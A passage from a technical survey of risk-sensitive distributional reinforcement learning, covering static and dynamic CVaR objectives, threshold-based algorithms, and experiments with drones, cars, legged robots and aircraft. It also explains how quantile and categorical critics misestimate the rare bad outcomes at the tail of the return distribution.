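Lim and Malik proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that the step-by-step rule does not in general converge to the policy with the best static CVaR, even when that policy depends only on the current state. In their test problem, the error occurs without rare disasters. The agent chooses three times between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over three steps, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the noisier reward is the better choice for the whole episode at any $\alpha$ above roughly 0.63. The last step taken by itself has no such cancellation, so the steadier reward has the higher CVaR up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.83. Between these two levels, the step-by-step agent is more cautious than its designer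 specified.

The learned distributions may also fail to converge. Zhou and colleagues change the sure loss in their example to 10, so that both actions at the second step have a CVaR of -10. The CVaR of gambling at the first step is then 79 if the agent breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, and -20 if it doesn't. Two critics that agree on the CVaR of every action can therefore differ by 99 in CVaR after a single update, so the update is not a contraction in CVaR. Ties between means, discussed in the previous section, can also make the learned distributions jump without changing the means, but this jump changes the CVaR that the agent uses to choose its actions.

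### Carrying a threshold through the episode

The main remedy rests on a formula for CVaR that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b - Z)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here $(x)^+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so $(b-Z)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold $b$. Raising $b by one small unit adds one unit to the first term and $F(b)/\alpha$ units to the penalty. The best $b$ is therefore where $F(b)$ reaches $\alpha$, which is the VaR. For the risky action in the first section, $b = 20$ gives $20 - 0.04 \times 100/0.1 = -20$, the correct CVaR. Thresholds of 0 and 30 give lower values, -32 and -110.

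The formula helps because, once $b$ is fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average, and averages can be worked out backwards one step at a time. Suppose the agent receives a reward $r$ and will collect a further return $Z'$. Then

$$(b - r - \gamma Z')^+ = \gamma\Big(\frac{b-r}{\gamma} - Z'\Big)^+$$

The agent faces the same kind of problem as before, with the new threshold $b' = (b-r)/\gamma$. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an agent that treats the pair of state and threshold as its state needs no other memory of the past to act optimally.

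1. For every state $s$ and threshold $b$, find the smallest expected shortfall $W(s,b)$ that any policy can achieve, using the recursion $W(s,b) = \min_a \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[W\big(S', (b-R)/\gamma\big)\big]$. At the end of an episode, $W(s,b)$ is $b^+$.
2. In the initial state $s_0$, pick the $b$ that maximises $b - W(s_0,b)/\alpha$.
3. Act by the policy found in step 1, and replace $b$ with $(b-r)/\gamma$ after each reward.

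In the example with two gambles, a starting threshold of 90 gives the maximum, and the agent gambles at the first step. The table shows what it faces at the second step.

| First gamble | New threshold | Expected shortfall if it gambles again | Expected shortfall if it takes the sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 | -10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays -10 | 100 | 11 | 105 |

The agent gambles again after a loss. It loses the first gamble one time in ten, so its expected shortfall at the start is 1.1, and its CVaR is $90 - 1.1/0.1 = 79$.

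How cautious the agent is now depends on its luck so far, and descriptions of that dependence seem to conflict. Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a large reward, and Moghimi and Ku that it becomes more careful after a favourable run. Both can be right, because the agent guards against bad outcomes only when the threshold $b$ lies within the range of returns it can still earn. If $b$ is above that range, every action leads to a shortfall, and the agent minimises the average shortfall by maximising its mean return. If $b$ is below the range, no action leads to a shortfall, and the agent can take risks freely. A moderate gain can lower $b$ into the range and make the agent more careful, while a large gain can lower it below the range and let the agent take more risk. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent reaches the second choice only after bad luck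 and with a threshold of 1, which is the most it can still win, so it should rank the two actions there by their means of 0.7 and 0.

Lim and Malik combine the threshold with an ordinary quantile critic. Their agent starts with the action that has the highest CVaR and sets $b$ to that action's $\alpha$-quantile. After each reward, it updates $b$ and picks the action with the smallest average of $(b-\theta_i)^+$ over the $N$ points. During training, it stores $b$ with every transition and uses it to choose the next action in the target.

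This agent keeps one distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold. This is a simplification, because the threshold affects later choices and therefore the distribution of returns. Lim and Malik prove that an agent acting this way on exact distributions follows the optimal policy, provided that policy is unique and does not depend on $b$. They leave open whether learning converges to those distributions, though it did on small problems with known solutions. Zhou and colleagues object that the agent takes its threshold from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution also affect which policy it finds.

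Zhou and colleagues propose a critic that takes the history of states and actions as input and predicts the return of the whole episode, including the part already collected. The method works for any distortion risk measure, including CVaR. It depends on leaving past rewards out of the history, because adding a known sum to every possible return changes the CVaR of every action by the same amount and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The past can change the ranking only if the critic still treats past rewards as uncertain. In the two-gamble example, the critic assigns 79 to a second gamble and -15 to a sure loss, without the result of the first gamble as input.

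Zhou and colleagues mostly assume that an action always leads to the same next state. When the next state depends on chance, the agent can sometimes tell from it how earlier gambles turned out. The critic's distribution then leaves out the outcomes that did not happen, so the agent is again judging risk from the middle of the episode. Even for deterministic transitions, they prove that each round of policy improvement does not make the policy worse, but not that learning converges from an arbitrary initial critic.

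### Giving the threshold method a usable reward

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, identify two practical faults in Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, which contains no reward term. The agent gets feedback only at the end of the episode, when the final shortfall is known, so it has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the shortfall, even if the environment provides informative rewards at every step. In a task that never ends, the agent gets no feedback.

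The recursion also holds if $W$ is zero everywhere, since both sides are then zero, but this solution is useless because it ranks all actions equally. Muni and colleagues prove that for tasks without an end it is the only bounded solution, so an algorithm that starts with bounded estimates converges to it. The true $W$ is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as $b$ rises. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence result applies only to functions of a particular shape, and Muni and colleagues see no clear way to enforce that shape on a neural network.

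Their solution is to reward the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

$$\tilde r = b^+ - (b - r)^+$$

The first term is the shortfall if the agent earned nothing more, and the second is the shortfall after it has received $r$. Since $(b-r)^+$ equals $\gamma (b')^+$, the second term at one step cancels the discounted first term at the next. Over an episode that starts with threshold $b_0$, the discounted sum of these rewards is $b_0^+ - (b_0 - Z)^+$. Maximising the average of this sum is therefore the same as minimising the expected shortfall.

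Muni and colleagues illustrate this with $\gamma = 0.5$, a starting threshold of 0 and rewards of 1, -3 and 1, followed by zeros.

| Step | Reward $r$ | Threshold $b$ | New reward $\tilde r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -3 | -2 | -1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The discounted new rewards add up to $-0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$. The actual return is also -0.25, which is 0.25 below the starting threshold. Under the old scheme, the agent would have received zero reward at each of these steps.

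If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, the new values stay within $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of zero. Muni and colleagues prove that the new update is a contraction on all bounded functions and that its only fixed point is the correct value function. They also show that thresholds outside the range of possible returns need no separate treatment, so a finite grid of thresholds is enough. With grid spacing $\Delta$, the resulting error in the best achievable CVaR is at most

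$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

This worst-case bound is 9.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the grid spacing is 0.01, in a task where rewards between -1 and 0 can add up to -100. A smaller $\alpha$ magnifies the error from the grid, just as it magnifies errors in the probability of disaster.

Muni and colleagues' version of Q-learning also learns more efficiently from experience. Lim and Malik had warned that an agent might need to experience each transition many times, under different thresholds. Here the agent calculates the next threshold from the old one and the reward, so a single transition updates every threshold on the grid. One training run covers all levels of caution, because $\alpha$ affects only the choice of starting threshold. Convergence requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Muni and colleagues have tested the method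 only on a small grid world, with tables instead of neural networks.

### From one threshold to many

The threshold method inherits a weakness of CVaR. In the two-gamble example, an agent that has won the first gamble is indifferent between a sure loss of 5 and a second gamble with a mean of 89, because neither can take its total below 90. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success". Moghimi and Ku avoid it by optimising static spectral risk measures, which can give some weight to good outcomes.

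They use the fact that a spectral risk measure can be written as a maximum, just as CVaR can, but over concave functions $h$ of the return instead of a number $b$. For a fixed $h$, the agent maximises the average of $h(Z)$. The best $h$ is a weighted sum of CVaR-like pieces, each bending at a different quantile of the return distribution. For half mean and half CVaR at 10%, $h$ has a slope of 5.5 below the 10% quantile and 0.5 above it, so a point of return below that quantile counts eleven times as much as a point above it. Because returns above the quantile still count, an agent with this objective would gamble again after winning the first gamble.

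With several thresholds in play, it is simpler to record what the agent has collected than to move each threshold. Moghimi and Ku add two numbers to the state: the discounted reward so far, $m$, and the current discount, $c$, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step. The agent then values an action by

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(m + c\,Z(s,m,c,a)\big)\big]$$

where $Z$ is the return still to come. The function $h$ is therefore always applied to the return of the whole episode, as seen from the start.

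Training alternates between two stages. In one, the agent uses a closed formula to compute $h$ from the critic's quantiles for the initial state. In the other, it keeps $h$ fixed while it improves its policy and updates its critic. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Moghimi and Ku prove that the policy converges to the best one available for a given $h$, and that alternating the stages never lowers the static risk measure. Training may still stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve, so the whole procedure is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Its guarantee also assumes that the return distributions are correct, and Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that the critic is less accurate when an agent learns offline.

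### The case for dynamic risk

A different response to time inconsistency is to change the objective. A dynamic risk measure applies CVaR at every step to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state:

$$D(s,a) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} D(S',a')\Big]$$

This update resembles the step-by-step rule, but it passes back a single number from each state instead of a whole distribution. The change provides much of what static CVaR lacks. Lim and Malik note that the update is a contraction and that some optimal policy depends on the current state alone, so the agent needs no threshold. Planning by $D$ is also consistent over time, meaning that the agent has no reason to depart from its plan later.

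The step-by-step rule does not optimise dynamic CVaR either. One of Lim and Malik's examples offers a choice between a small certain reward and a lottery that pays 1 unless two stages both fail. Suppose each stage fails with probability 0.2, the certain reward is 0.01, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The lottery fails 4% of the time, so its static CVaR is 0.6, and the step-by-step agent correctly chooses it by that measure. If the first stage fails, however, the worst tenth of outcomes at the second stage are all failures, so that branch is worth 0. The branch has probability 0.2, which is enough to fill the worst tenth at the first stage too. The lottery's dynamic CVaR is therefore 0, and an agent optimising that measure would take the certain 0.01.

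Such compounding can make a dynamic agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their earlier example so that a loss of 5 occurs only if four successive events, each with probability 0.1, all occur. The loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ it fills the worst tenth of outcomes at every stage, so the dynamic agent values the gamble at the start as if the loss were certain. It therefore prefers a certain loss of 4. With $T$ stages of chance, an outcome with probability $\alpha^T$ can determine the choice, so the agent may depend on estimates of events far rarer than its nominal $\alpha$ suggests.

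Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic about the episode as a whole. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.1 to a guaranteed return of 60, and otherwise to a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05. At the 10% level, the gamble's CVaR and the action's dynamic CVaR are both 50. But in the worst tenth of all episodes, 45% return 0 and 55% return 60, for an average of 33. The dynamic value is therefore neither the average of the worst tenth of episodes nor a reliable bound on it, which is why Lim and Malik call it hard to interpret.

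Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a grid world where leaving on the right pays 3, leaving on the left costs 2 and falling off the bottom costs 15. Any move may push the agent down a row, and moves to the right do so twice as often. At $\alpha = 0.18$, the dynamic agent heads left from the start. The step-by-step agent sets out to the right but turns back once it has slipped. The agent that plans for static CVaR heads right from every square, including those in the bottom row, where it would turn left if it had started there. (Gagne and Dayan computed its policy by adjusting $\alpha$ along the path instead of tracking a threshold. Muni and colleagues cite later analyses which found that algorithms based on this decomposition do not recover the true optimal policy.)

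The most intuitive argument for dynamic risk is that the static agent stays beside the drop. After bad luck, an agent that optimises static CVaR may stop avoiding danger, because its episode is already in the worst tenth and it can only raise the average there. This makes sense if only the final total matters, as with a fuel budget, but it is harder to defend if someone has to live with the risk at each stage. Zhou and colleagues favour static risk because, they argue, people care more about the risk of a whole course of decisions, and they note its use in finance and medicine. Moghimi and Ku also object to dynamic risk on practical grounds, because computing policy gradients requires a model of the environment and it is hard to choose an $\alpha$ that does not make the agent far too cautious.

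### What an error in the tail does to a correct rule

The methods for static risk still depend on the learned tail. Lim and Malik's agent and Moghimi and Ku's use it both to compare actions and to set the standard for that comparison, which is either the threshold $b$ or the function $h$.

In the two-gamble example, suppose the agent knows the odds of every gamble but starts with the wrong threshold. With $b = -10$ instead of 90, taking both sure losses produces no shortfall, while taking both gambles produces a shortfall of 10 in one case out of a hundred. The agent therefore accepts both losses, as the step-by-step agent did. If $b$ is instead higher than every possible return, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean, so the agent is risk-neutral whatever $\alpha$ its designer chose. A critic that overestimates the low quantiles of the initial state can therefore remove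 an agent's caution even if its predictions for all later states are correct. These agents need an accurate tail estimate, but it is not sufficient, since the step-by-step agent had exact distributions and still gave up a CVaR of 79 for one of -10.

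## What cautious agents do differently in experiments

In the 2018 paper that introduced IQN, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues ran an early test of risk-averse agents, comparing IQN's scores on six Atari games under several risk measures. The risk-averse versions clearly outscored the risk-neutral one in Asterix and Assault, though the most cautious version, with CVaR at 10%, did somewhat worse in two other games.

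It is odd for a cautious agent to score higher on average than a risk-neutral one, because no policy can have a higher mean return than the policy that maximises the mean. When this happens, the risk-neutral agent has not found that policy. It may have overestimated risky actions, or learned from poor data because it failed so often. In these cases caution makes up for a fault in learning. Atari agents also train on discounted and clipped rewards, so the score is not exactly what they maximise. If caution instead lowers the average and makes bad outcomes rarer, the agent is making the trade that its risk measure is meant to produce. Robot experiments have produced both results, but they mostly measure performance and do not test whether the predicted tail is accurate.

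### A drone with five levels of caution

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, trained an IQN in simulation to fly a 27.5-gram quadcopter through a cluttered space to a goal. The drone detects obstacles with four lasers at right angles to one another and misses anything between the beams. The reward is +50 for reaching the goal, −25 for a collision and −0.1 for most time steps. Each training episode used a new CVaR level. They then tested the IQN at five fixed levels, in 100 random layouts for each of three obstacle counts. With 12 obstacles, the results were as follows.

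| CVaR level $\alpha$ | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Mean flight time | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (risk-neutral) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s | 16.3 |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s | 19.8 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s | 21.6 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s | 20.4 |

A DQN, which learns only mean returns, was trained in the same way and collided in 39% of these layouts, about as often as the risk-neutral IQN. Learning the return distribution therefore made the flights safer only when the drone also used the lower end of that distribution to choose its actions.

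The mean return rises as $\alpha$ falls to 0.25, so the agent meant to maximise the mean return did not achieve the highest one. The blind spots between the drone's lasers may be partly responsible. Training may also contribute, because one network learned from flights at every level of caution and its predictions may not fit any single level. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the drone has the fewest collisions but fails to finish about a quarter of its flights within the 20-second limit. With only two obstacles, the level of caution makes little difference, and collision rates stay between 9% and 13%.

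Liu and colleagues then let the drone adjust $\alpha$ in flight. It becomes more cautious as the lower half of its predicted return distribution widens, and less cautious as that half narrows. With 12 obstacles, this version reached the goal in 70% of layouts and collided in 15%, and its mean flight time was 11.8 seconds. In 15 real flights per agent, the adaptive drone and the one fixed at $\alpha = 0.1$ never collided, while the risk-neutral drone collided five times. The adaptive drone was also faster than the fixed cautious one in all three test environments. None of the agents could get out of a U-shaped obstacle, which they had probably rarely encountered in training.

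The adaptive rule treats the predicted spread as a measure of uncertainty in the environment. Liu and colleagues showed that the drone flew better with this signal, but did not compare the predicted spread or tail with the returns of actual flights.

### Fast driving with fewer crashes

Caution during training also affects what an agent learns, because it changes the data the agent collects. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) studied this in *RACER* with a one-tenth-scale car that learned off-road driving by trial and error in the real world. Their agent, RACER, trains its actor to maximise CVaR and uses an ensemble of independently trained categorical critics. It starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when the critics predict that faster driving has a good CVaR.

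RACER pools the critics' predictions into one distribution before computing the CVaR, which gives pessimistic critics extra influence. Suppose four of five critics predict a certain return of 20, while the fifth predicts an equal chance of 20 and a crash worth -80. In the pooled distribution, the crash has a probability of 10%. The mean is 10, but the CVaR at 10% is -80, whereas averaging the five separate CVaRs would give 0. Stachowicz and Levine wanted this effect because they consider model uncertainty a greater cause of crashes early in training than randomness in the environment.

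On a figure-eight course, the real car crashed twice while learning with RACER, both times at 2 m/s or less, and reached an average speed of 3.32 m/s. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns only mean returns, the car crashed four times, twice at higher speeds, and reached 2.92 m/s. These crash counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine trained each agent five times for 250,000 steps and counted rollovers.

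| Agent | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Both additions prevent rollovers. But all three versions of RACER keep the distributional critic and the CVaR objective, so the table does not separate the effects of those two. A sweep over risk levels comes closer to doing so. Optimizing for roughly the worst tenth of returns gave a faster car and far fewer rollovers than risk-neutral training, but optimizing for the worst 5% or less sharply reduced speed. (The paper numbers risk levels in reverse, so its 0.9 means the worst tenth.) The risk level also controls how fast the speed limit rises, so even this comparison mixes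 the effects of cautious driving and a gentler training schedule.

Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer crashes in the data, the critic uses less of its capacity on extreme outcomes and estimates returns more accurately early in training. If so, the extra speed comes from better learning, as it probably did for the drone.

The critics' predictions were also examined in a few simulated states. Shortly before one rollover, only one critic in the ensemble had identified the danger. The mean of the pooled distribution stayed high, but its CVaR fell at once. This example doesn't show how often the predicted crashes happen. Measuring that would require comparing many predictions with their outcomes.

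### Refusing a step, and holding back near a stall

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) let the operator of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, adjust how much risk it takes. They used the Wang risk measure, which reweights all quantiles smoothly instead of discarding those above a cut-off. At the most cautious setting used in training, the worst tenth of returns gets 59% of the weight and the better half gets 7%. The opposite setting gives the best returns the most weight, which makes the robot risk-seeking.

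The researchers commanded the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 m/s and recorded whether it refused, tried and failed, or succeeded. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm step: refused / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

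The robot did not climb the high step at any setting, so refusing was sensible. On the low step, the risk-seeking robot had the most successes and the fewest failed attempts, so there is no sign that caution made it safer there. With only eight tries per setting, these differences may be due to chance.

In simulation, the cautious settings led to fewer falls and other early terminations, but the robot followed its speed commands less closely. Average return again generally rose with caution, although Schneider and colleagues could do only one training run per method for this comparison. A version that used CVaR did worst, perhaps because ignoring part of the distribution made training less stable. They also tried to produce caution without a distribution by scaling down the reward for following speed commands. When they reduced that reward to zero, the robot stopped walking.

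The distributional critic by itself did not raise the average return. Schneider and colleagues trained ten policies with it to maximise the mean, and ten with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm on which theirs is based. The average return was 27.6 with the distributional critic and 27.9 with PPO. The changes in behaviour therefore come from the risk setting. It is still unclear whether the robot refused the high step because it had estimated the risk correctly. Schneider and colleagues list the match between the estimated and the true return distribution as a question for further research.

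The distributional critic mattered more than caution in a flight simulator. In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) trained agents to hold a simulated Cessna Citation II at commanded pitch and roll angles. They compared SAC with two distributional versions of it, one risk-neutral and one with a mild Wang setting that gives the worst tenth of returns 22% of the weight, using ten agents in each group. The standard deviation of the returns was 177 for SAC, 32 for the risk-neutral distributional agents and 31 for the risk-averse ones, so caution can explain almost none of the improvement in consistency. Mean returns did not differ significantly. Caution may have slowed learning slightly, since sample efficiency rose by 34% over SAC in the risk-neutral group and by 29% in the risk-averse one.

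Seres and colleagues commanded both agents to pitch the aircraft to 45 degrees, which it cannot reach without stalling. The risk-neutral agent deflected the elevator further, set off oscillations and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent limited the angle of attack to 10 degrees and kept climbing. Its return for the episode was lower, because the reward depends only on how closely the aircraft follows the commands. This is the trade-off described at the start of the section, in which an agent accepts a lower average reward to avoid a dangerous outcome.

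Seres and colleagues expected high uncertainty near a stall, partly because the agents had explored such conditions little. They argue that the source of this uncertainty does not matter for safety, since an agent should avoid both unfamiliar and highly random actions. The argument holds only if the critic predicts a wide spread of returns where it lacks experience. The manoeuvre is consistent with that, but they did not compare the predicted distribution with the returns from repeated simulated flights from the same state.

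### Quantile critics under a cost limit

Much recent work keeps safety separate from reward. The agent maximises its mean return while keeping a total cost, such as the number of contacts with hazards, below a limit. The worst outcomes are in the upper tail of the cost distribution.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) present an agent of this type, COX-Q, in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. It has five quantile critics for reward and five for cost. Critics tend to overestimate rewards and underestimate costs during learning, which COX-Q can counter by dropping the highest reward quantiles and the lowest cost quantiles from its training targets. It computes CVaR over roughly the worst half of predicted costs, a much milder setting than the worst tenth. It also explores optimistically, trying actions that might earn more than its current policy, but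 stays closer to that policy when exploring further would push the expected cost over the limit.

Li and colleagues trained each agent ten times on four simulated walking robots with speed limits and on five navigation tasks with hazards. On the walking tasks, COX-Q earned high returns and soon had test costs near zero. The paper's main text gives the cost limit for these tasks as 5, but its appendix gives it as 25. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the returns of the other agents, and its costs settled below the limit of 10.

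When Li and colleagues removed the exploration method and kept the critics, the agent still earned higher returns than the rival algorithms, so the critics explain most of the gain in reward. The exploration method helped mainly by controlling costs during training on the walking tasks. It made little difference on the navigation tasks, because reward and cost rarely conflicted there.

Unlike the drone, car and legged-robot studies above, this one systematically compared predictions with outcomes. For the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues subtracted the costs recorded in test episodes from those the critics had predicted. Early in training, COX-Q underestimated costs and broke the limit. Its error later settled around zero, while the rival critics remained too pessimistic or unstable. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger obstacle than poor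 exploration. However, the comparison measures bias in the estimated cost, and a critic can have little bias while misjudging the worst few per cent of outcomes.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tail from recorded costs instead of a critic's predictions. In its reach-avoid task, a simulated wheeled robot must drive to a random goal while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas that it can physically cross. The algorithm smooths the recorded costs of safety violations into a distribution, computes its CVaR and adds a risk penalty to the loss of a quantile critic. The paper counts CVaR levels of 90% and above, which cover the worst tenth of costs or less, as risk-averse. The robot reached its goal more often and collided less than it did with risk-neutral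 methods.

Enwerem and colleagues tested their CVaR estimator on an artificial heavy-tailed distribution whose true CVaR was known. They report that the estimate improved between 100 and 10,000 samples, but caution that more samples may not make the estimated distribution much more accurate. The test evaluates the smoothing method but doesn't show whether the robot's own violations were estimated correctly.

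Moghimi and Ku (2025) report that their static spectral agents consistently outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods, both online and offline. Like the Atari scores, this result is only weak evidence that the critic's tail estimates are accurate.

### Caution that stops the agent

A low failure count may only mean that the agent does very little. Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with WCSAC, an earlier CVaR-based agent whose critic assumes that returns follow a normal distribution. On a simulated running robot, WCSAC failed 14 times during training and SAC failed 152 times, but WCSAC's final speed was 0.03 m/s, compared with 7.67 m/s for SAC. In the flat driving task, WCSAC was also slow and still rolled over 253 times. Stachowicz and Levine describe its training as unstable, so its poor results may come more from the critic than from the risk measure. A normal distribution has a single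 peak, so it cannot represent a small cluster of crashes separate from a large cluster of successful runs.

The driving tests of Li and colleagues contain a similar case. They trained each agent once per scenario and then ran 2,000 test episodes. The table compares COX-Q with ORAC, which also explores optimistically and had the same kind of critic in this test.

| Scenario | COX-Q: collisions | COX-Q: timeouts | ORAC: collisions | ORAC: timeouts |
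|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 99 | 0 | 97 | 887 |
| Intersection | 12 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 21 | 5 | 28 | 86 |

In the overtaking scenario, ORAC failed to reach the goal in time in 44% of episodes and collided about as often as COX-Q. Both agents use the same critic design, which suggests that the exploration rule caused the difference, but each agent was trained only once, so it could also be chance. ORAC was not cautious during training either, with 3,215 collisions and off-road events in this scenario, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q.

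Training settings can also produce excessive caution. Li and colleagues found that CAL, another competing method, quickly became over-conservative when costs were sparse if it was updated 20 times per step of experience, as in its original experiments. They reduced this to one update per step. Such pessimism can be hard to unlearn because an agent that overestimates the risk of an action stops choosing it, and then collects little of the experience that would correct the estimate.

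### Using the tail to choose training conditions

An agent can also use a predicted tail without choosing its actions more cautiously. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) train a quantile critic to predict future safety costs, such as leg collisions and excessive tilting. They average the top two of its 32 quantiles, roughly the worst 6% of costs, and use the result to choose the terrain and random disturbances the robot practises on. The policy still maximises the mean of its usual reward.

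They compared this with three other ways of choosing training conditions, using the same learning algorithm, the same amount of experience and six training runs for each. In a simulated test weighted towards difficult terrain, the failure rate was 4.8%, against 6.2% for the strongest alternative, which selects conditions where the robot's returns are changing fastest. This difference of 1.4 percentage points is about as large as the variation between training runs, and it shrank to 0.5 points in a test with even more difficult terrain. The hardware result is stronger, with 63% fewer lower-leg collisions on the real robot across three pairs of training runs and a reduction in every pair.

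Here safety improved without loss of success in simulation, and the gain came from the choice of training experience. The curriculum also depends less on accurate tail estimates from the critic than choosing actions by CVaR does, because it rescales the predicted risks so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the critic underestimated every tail by the same factor, the robot would still practise under the same conditions, but an agent comparing a risky action with a safe one of known value could choose differently.

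## How the stored form of a distribution distorts its tails

Even with unlimited experience, an agent can estimate the tail wrongly, because its critic can store only certain kinds of distribution. A quantile critic has a fixed number of points, and a categorical critic has a fixed grid of returns. The critic alters or loses outcomes that fall between the points or outside the grid. Limited data adds a separate source of error.

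### A disaster that falls between the points

The risky action in the first section returns 20 with probability 0.96 and -80 with probability 0.04. A critic with 10 quantile points estimates the quantiles at levels of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The -80 return occupies only the bottom 4% of the distribution, so even a perfectly trained critic stores 20 at all ten points. Its estimate of CVaR at 10% is 20 instead of the true -20, and the agent prefers the gamble to a certain 15. A smaller $\alpha$ doesn't help, because all ten points are the same.

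With $N$ points, the lowest level is $1/(2N)$, and the critic omits an outcome at the bottom of the distribution if its probability is smaller than that. If its probability is larger, the critic represents it with a whole number of points, which rounds its probability to the nearest multiple of $1/N$.

| Points | Points at -80 | Stored probability of disaster | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
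| 13 | 1 | 7.7% | -56.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | -30 |
| 25 | 1 | 4% | -20 |
| 32 | 1 | 3.1% | -11.3 |
| 51 | 2 | 3.9% | -19.2 |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | -20 |

Adding points reduces the largest possible error in the CVaR, which for this action is $50/(\alpha N)$. With 200 points, that is 2.5 at an $\alpha$ of 10% and 25 at an $\alpha$ of 1%. The actual error can still grow as points are added. The CVaR happens to be exact with 25 points but is off by almost 9 with 32.

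QR-DQN's critic stores a distribution as 200 points, so an outcome that happens once in 1,000 tries does not appear in it. Storing that outcome would take at least 500 points. The first section's example of an agent guarding against the worst 1% of cases depended on whether disaster happens more or less often than once in 2,000 tries, and for that the critic would need at least 1,000 points. Dabney and colleagues point out that a critic with more points can better distinguish rare outcomes at either end of the distribution. But they chose 200 by testing 10, 50, 100 and 200 on five Atari games, with agents that acted on the mean.

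IQN has no fixed list of levels, so it avoids this rounding. It still has to fit a curve that jumps from -80 to 20 at the 4% level, and a neural network may turn such a jump into a slope.

### A range that ends too soon

Suppose a categorical critic's atoms run from -10 to 20. The projection moves the disaster from -80 to the lowest atom, and the CVaR becomes

$$\frac{0.04 \times (-10) + 0.06 \times 20}{0.10} = 8$$

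instead of -20. The agent still declines the gamble, since 8 is less than 15. It would accept the same gamble over a safe action worth 7, however, and if the lowest atom were above 7.5 it would accept it over the safe 15 as well. The mean is also wrong, at 18.8 instead of 16. Earlier states take their training targets from this one, so they understate the disaster too.

Quantile critics avoid this problem because they have no preset range. The designer of a categorical critic can widen its range, but with the same number of atoms this makes the grid coarser. As the earlier C51 example showed, splitting a point's probability between two neighbouring atoms preserves the mean but adds spread. For returns inside the range, the projection can therefore lower the CVaR but not raise it.

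The added spread builds up. If the atoms are $\Delta$ apart, splitting a point adds a variance of at most $\Delta^2/4$. Each later update shrinks the accumulated variance by $\gamma^2$ and adds more, so in the long run it can reach

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4(1-\gamma^2)}$$

C51's 51 atoms between -10 and 10 are 0.4 apart. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this spacing can make the critic assign a standard deviation of up to 1.4 to a return that is actually certain, which makes a risk-averse agent too cautious. A range too narrow to include the worst returns makes the agent reckless, but widening it to run from -100 to 100 with the same 51 atoms raises the possible error in the standard deviation to 14.

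### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Quantile errors also pass from state to state and can hide outcomes that aren't rare. If the agent takes the risky action ten times in a row, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or 34%. A critic with 10 points that trained on complete, undiscounted returns would reflect this risk by storing 0 once, 100 twice and 200 seven times.

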